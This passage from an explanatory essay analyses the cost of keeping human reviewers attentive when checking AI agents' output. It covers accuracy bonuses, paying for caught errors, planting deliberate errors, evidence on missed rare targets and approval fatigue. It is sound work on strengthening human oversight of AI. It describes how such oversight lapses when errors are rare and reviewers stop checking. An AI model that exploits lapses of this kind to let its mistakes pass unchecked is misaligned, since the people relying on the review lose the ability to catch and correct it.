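- The reviewer cares only about pay and effort, so professional pride plays no part.
- Pay depends only on whether the final results are correct.

A simplified case shows where the paradox comes from. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth c and catches every error, while a careless one costs nothing and catches none. The employer pays a bonus B for each correct result. A reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus whenever the AI was right, which is on a share 1 − p of the items. Careful checking is worthwhile only if

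B − c ≥ B(1 − p), or B ≥ c ÷ p

If c is $5 (an invented figure), the bonus must be at least $50 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $500 at 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. Because the results are now all correct, the company pays the bonus on every item, most of which the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that no rule based only on accuracy can keep the cost below a fixed limit as errors become rarer, though the minimum cost they derive for complicated rules rises much more slowly.

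Now suppose the company pays the bonus only for caught errors. A careful reviewer earns it with probability p, so the bonus must still be at least c ÷ p, or $500 at a 1% error rate. At that rate the company pays it on only one item in a hundred, which averages $5 per item, and the average stays the same however reliable the AI is. This avoids most of the expense, but each caught error still costs $500, or $5,000 at a 0.1% error rate.

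It also makes reviewers' income unpredictable. Someone who reviews 30 items a day for 220 days a year (invented figures) would see about 660 errors at a 10% error rate but only about seven at 0.1%, each worth $5,000. Most people would want extra pay for taking that risk. The company would also have to confirm every reported error, because reviewers could profit from inventing some.

A company saves money by not paying for checks if an undetected error costs it less than c ÷ p. Wharton lists skipping checks among firms' rational responses, along with delaying the use of advanced AI and choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

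Bastani and Cachon's remedies each change one term in c ÷ p. An employer can lower c by making checking easier, or raise p by having people check the work where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also describes knowing when to trust the AI as a separate skill from finding and fixing errors.

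The choice of which cases people review can greatly change the minimum bonus. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but on 39.5% of those it was unsure about. With the $5 check, the minimum bonus would fall from about $41 to $13 if people saw only those sentences. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, so leaving out the other sentences would also lose less human attention. The drawback is that nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

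Whether extra money improves judgement is less clear. When Jain and colleagues offered unassisted raters a bonus for accuracy, the raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a uniform bonus could misdirect people's effort and reduce overall performance, while a bonus for the cases where human input was most valuable improved accuracy.

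### Planted errors and other ways to keep reviewers attentive

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show reviewers some wrong AI output and pay a bonus for catching it. The bonus then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. If 5% of items contain a planted error (an illustrative rate), the minimum bonus in the example is $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. The insurer would need about 105 reviewers instead of 100 to handle the extra items. It would also need a reliable way to keep planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching customers.

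An employer can plant errors by altering correct output or by reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected. The planted errors work only if reviewers cannot recognise them without doing the check. Yin and colleagues estimate large savings from the method, but their estimate comes from simulations in which reviewers respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts.

Airports have used a version of this, called threat image projection, for years. It adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

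People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are trying. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. Neither live feedback on which parts of the image people had not looked at nor making them wait before answering helped, according to the review in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Rewards reduced the effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

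Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in a series of images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the other images, whether half or all of the added images contained one. The students also searched about 8% longer before deciding that there was no T. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted that target. If this carries over to AI agents, planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agents make, and somebody has to update them when a new model makes different mistakes.

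*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), concerns approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. It recommends rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and designing software that makes them pause at important points. Rotation would reduce the productive minutes in the demand formula, so the company would need more reviewers, but each would be more likely to notice an error.

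### Where the calculation could mislead

A single number can't capture a reviewer's aptitude, knowledge of insurance and willingness to contradict a fluent explanation, and experience can sometimes make up for lower aptitude. The entrants may not be representative of the population. If they average half a standard deviation above its mean, the example yields 194 reviewers instead of 100.

A sharp threshold also exaggerates the difference between people on either side of it. In the simulated Patriot battles, performance declined gradually from one aptitude category to the next. About 15% of the insurer's entrants fall within half a standard deviation below the threshold, nearly as many as pass it, and the company could probably use many of them on easier claims. However, behaviour may change less gradually than ability. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers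 change abruptly in how they delegate and check. When Lijo told an AI reviewer how often the drafts it received were wrong, the reviewer also switched between checking and not checking instead of adjusting gradually.

The number of entrants depends on pay. If the insurer raised its threshold to two standard deviations, it would need about 2,090 entrants a year instead of 300 to keep 100 reviewers. Higher pay might attract them from other work, but some would be claims managers or doctors whose employers would be left short of staff. A government planning for a whole industry has to account for those shortages, even though a single company can ignore them.

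The demand formula may be the least accurate because it counts every review as new work. The insurer's agents are copies of the same model, so they are likely to repeat the same mistakes. Once an expert has decided how to handle a type of claim, the insurer can add that decision to every copy's instructions. If such rules could settle 40% of the cases now sent to people (an invented share), the insurer would need 60 reviewers instead of 100. A wrong rule could then affect up to 1,200 claims a day, so the few people who write the rules would need to be better than the reviewers they replace.
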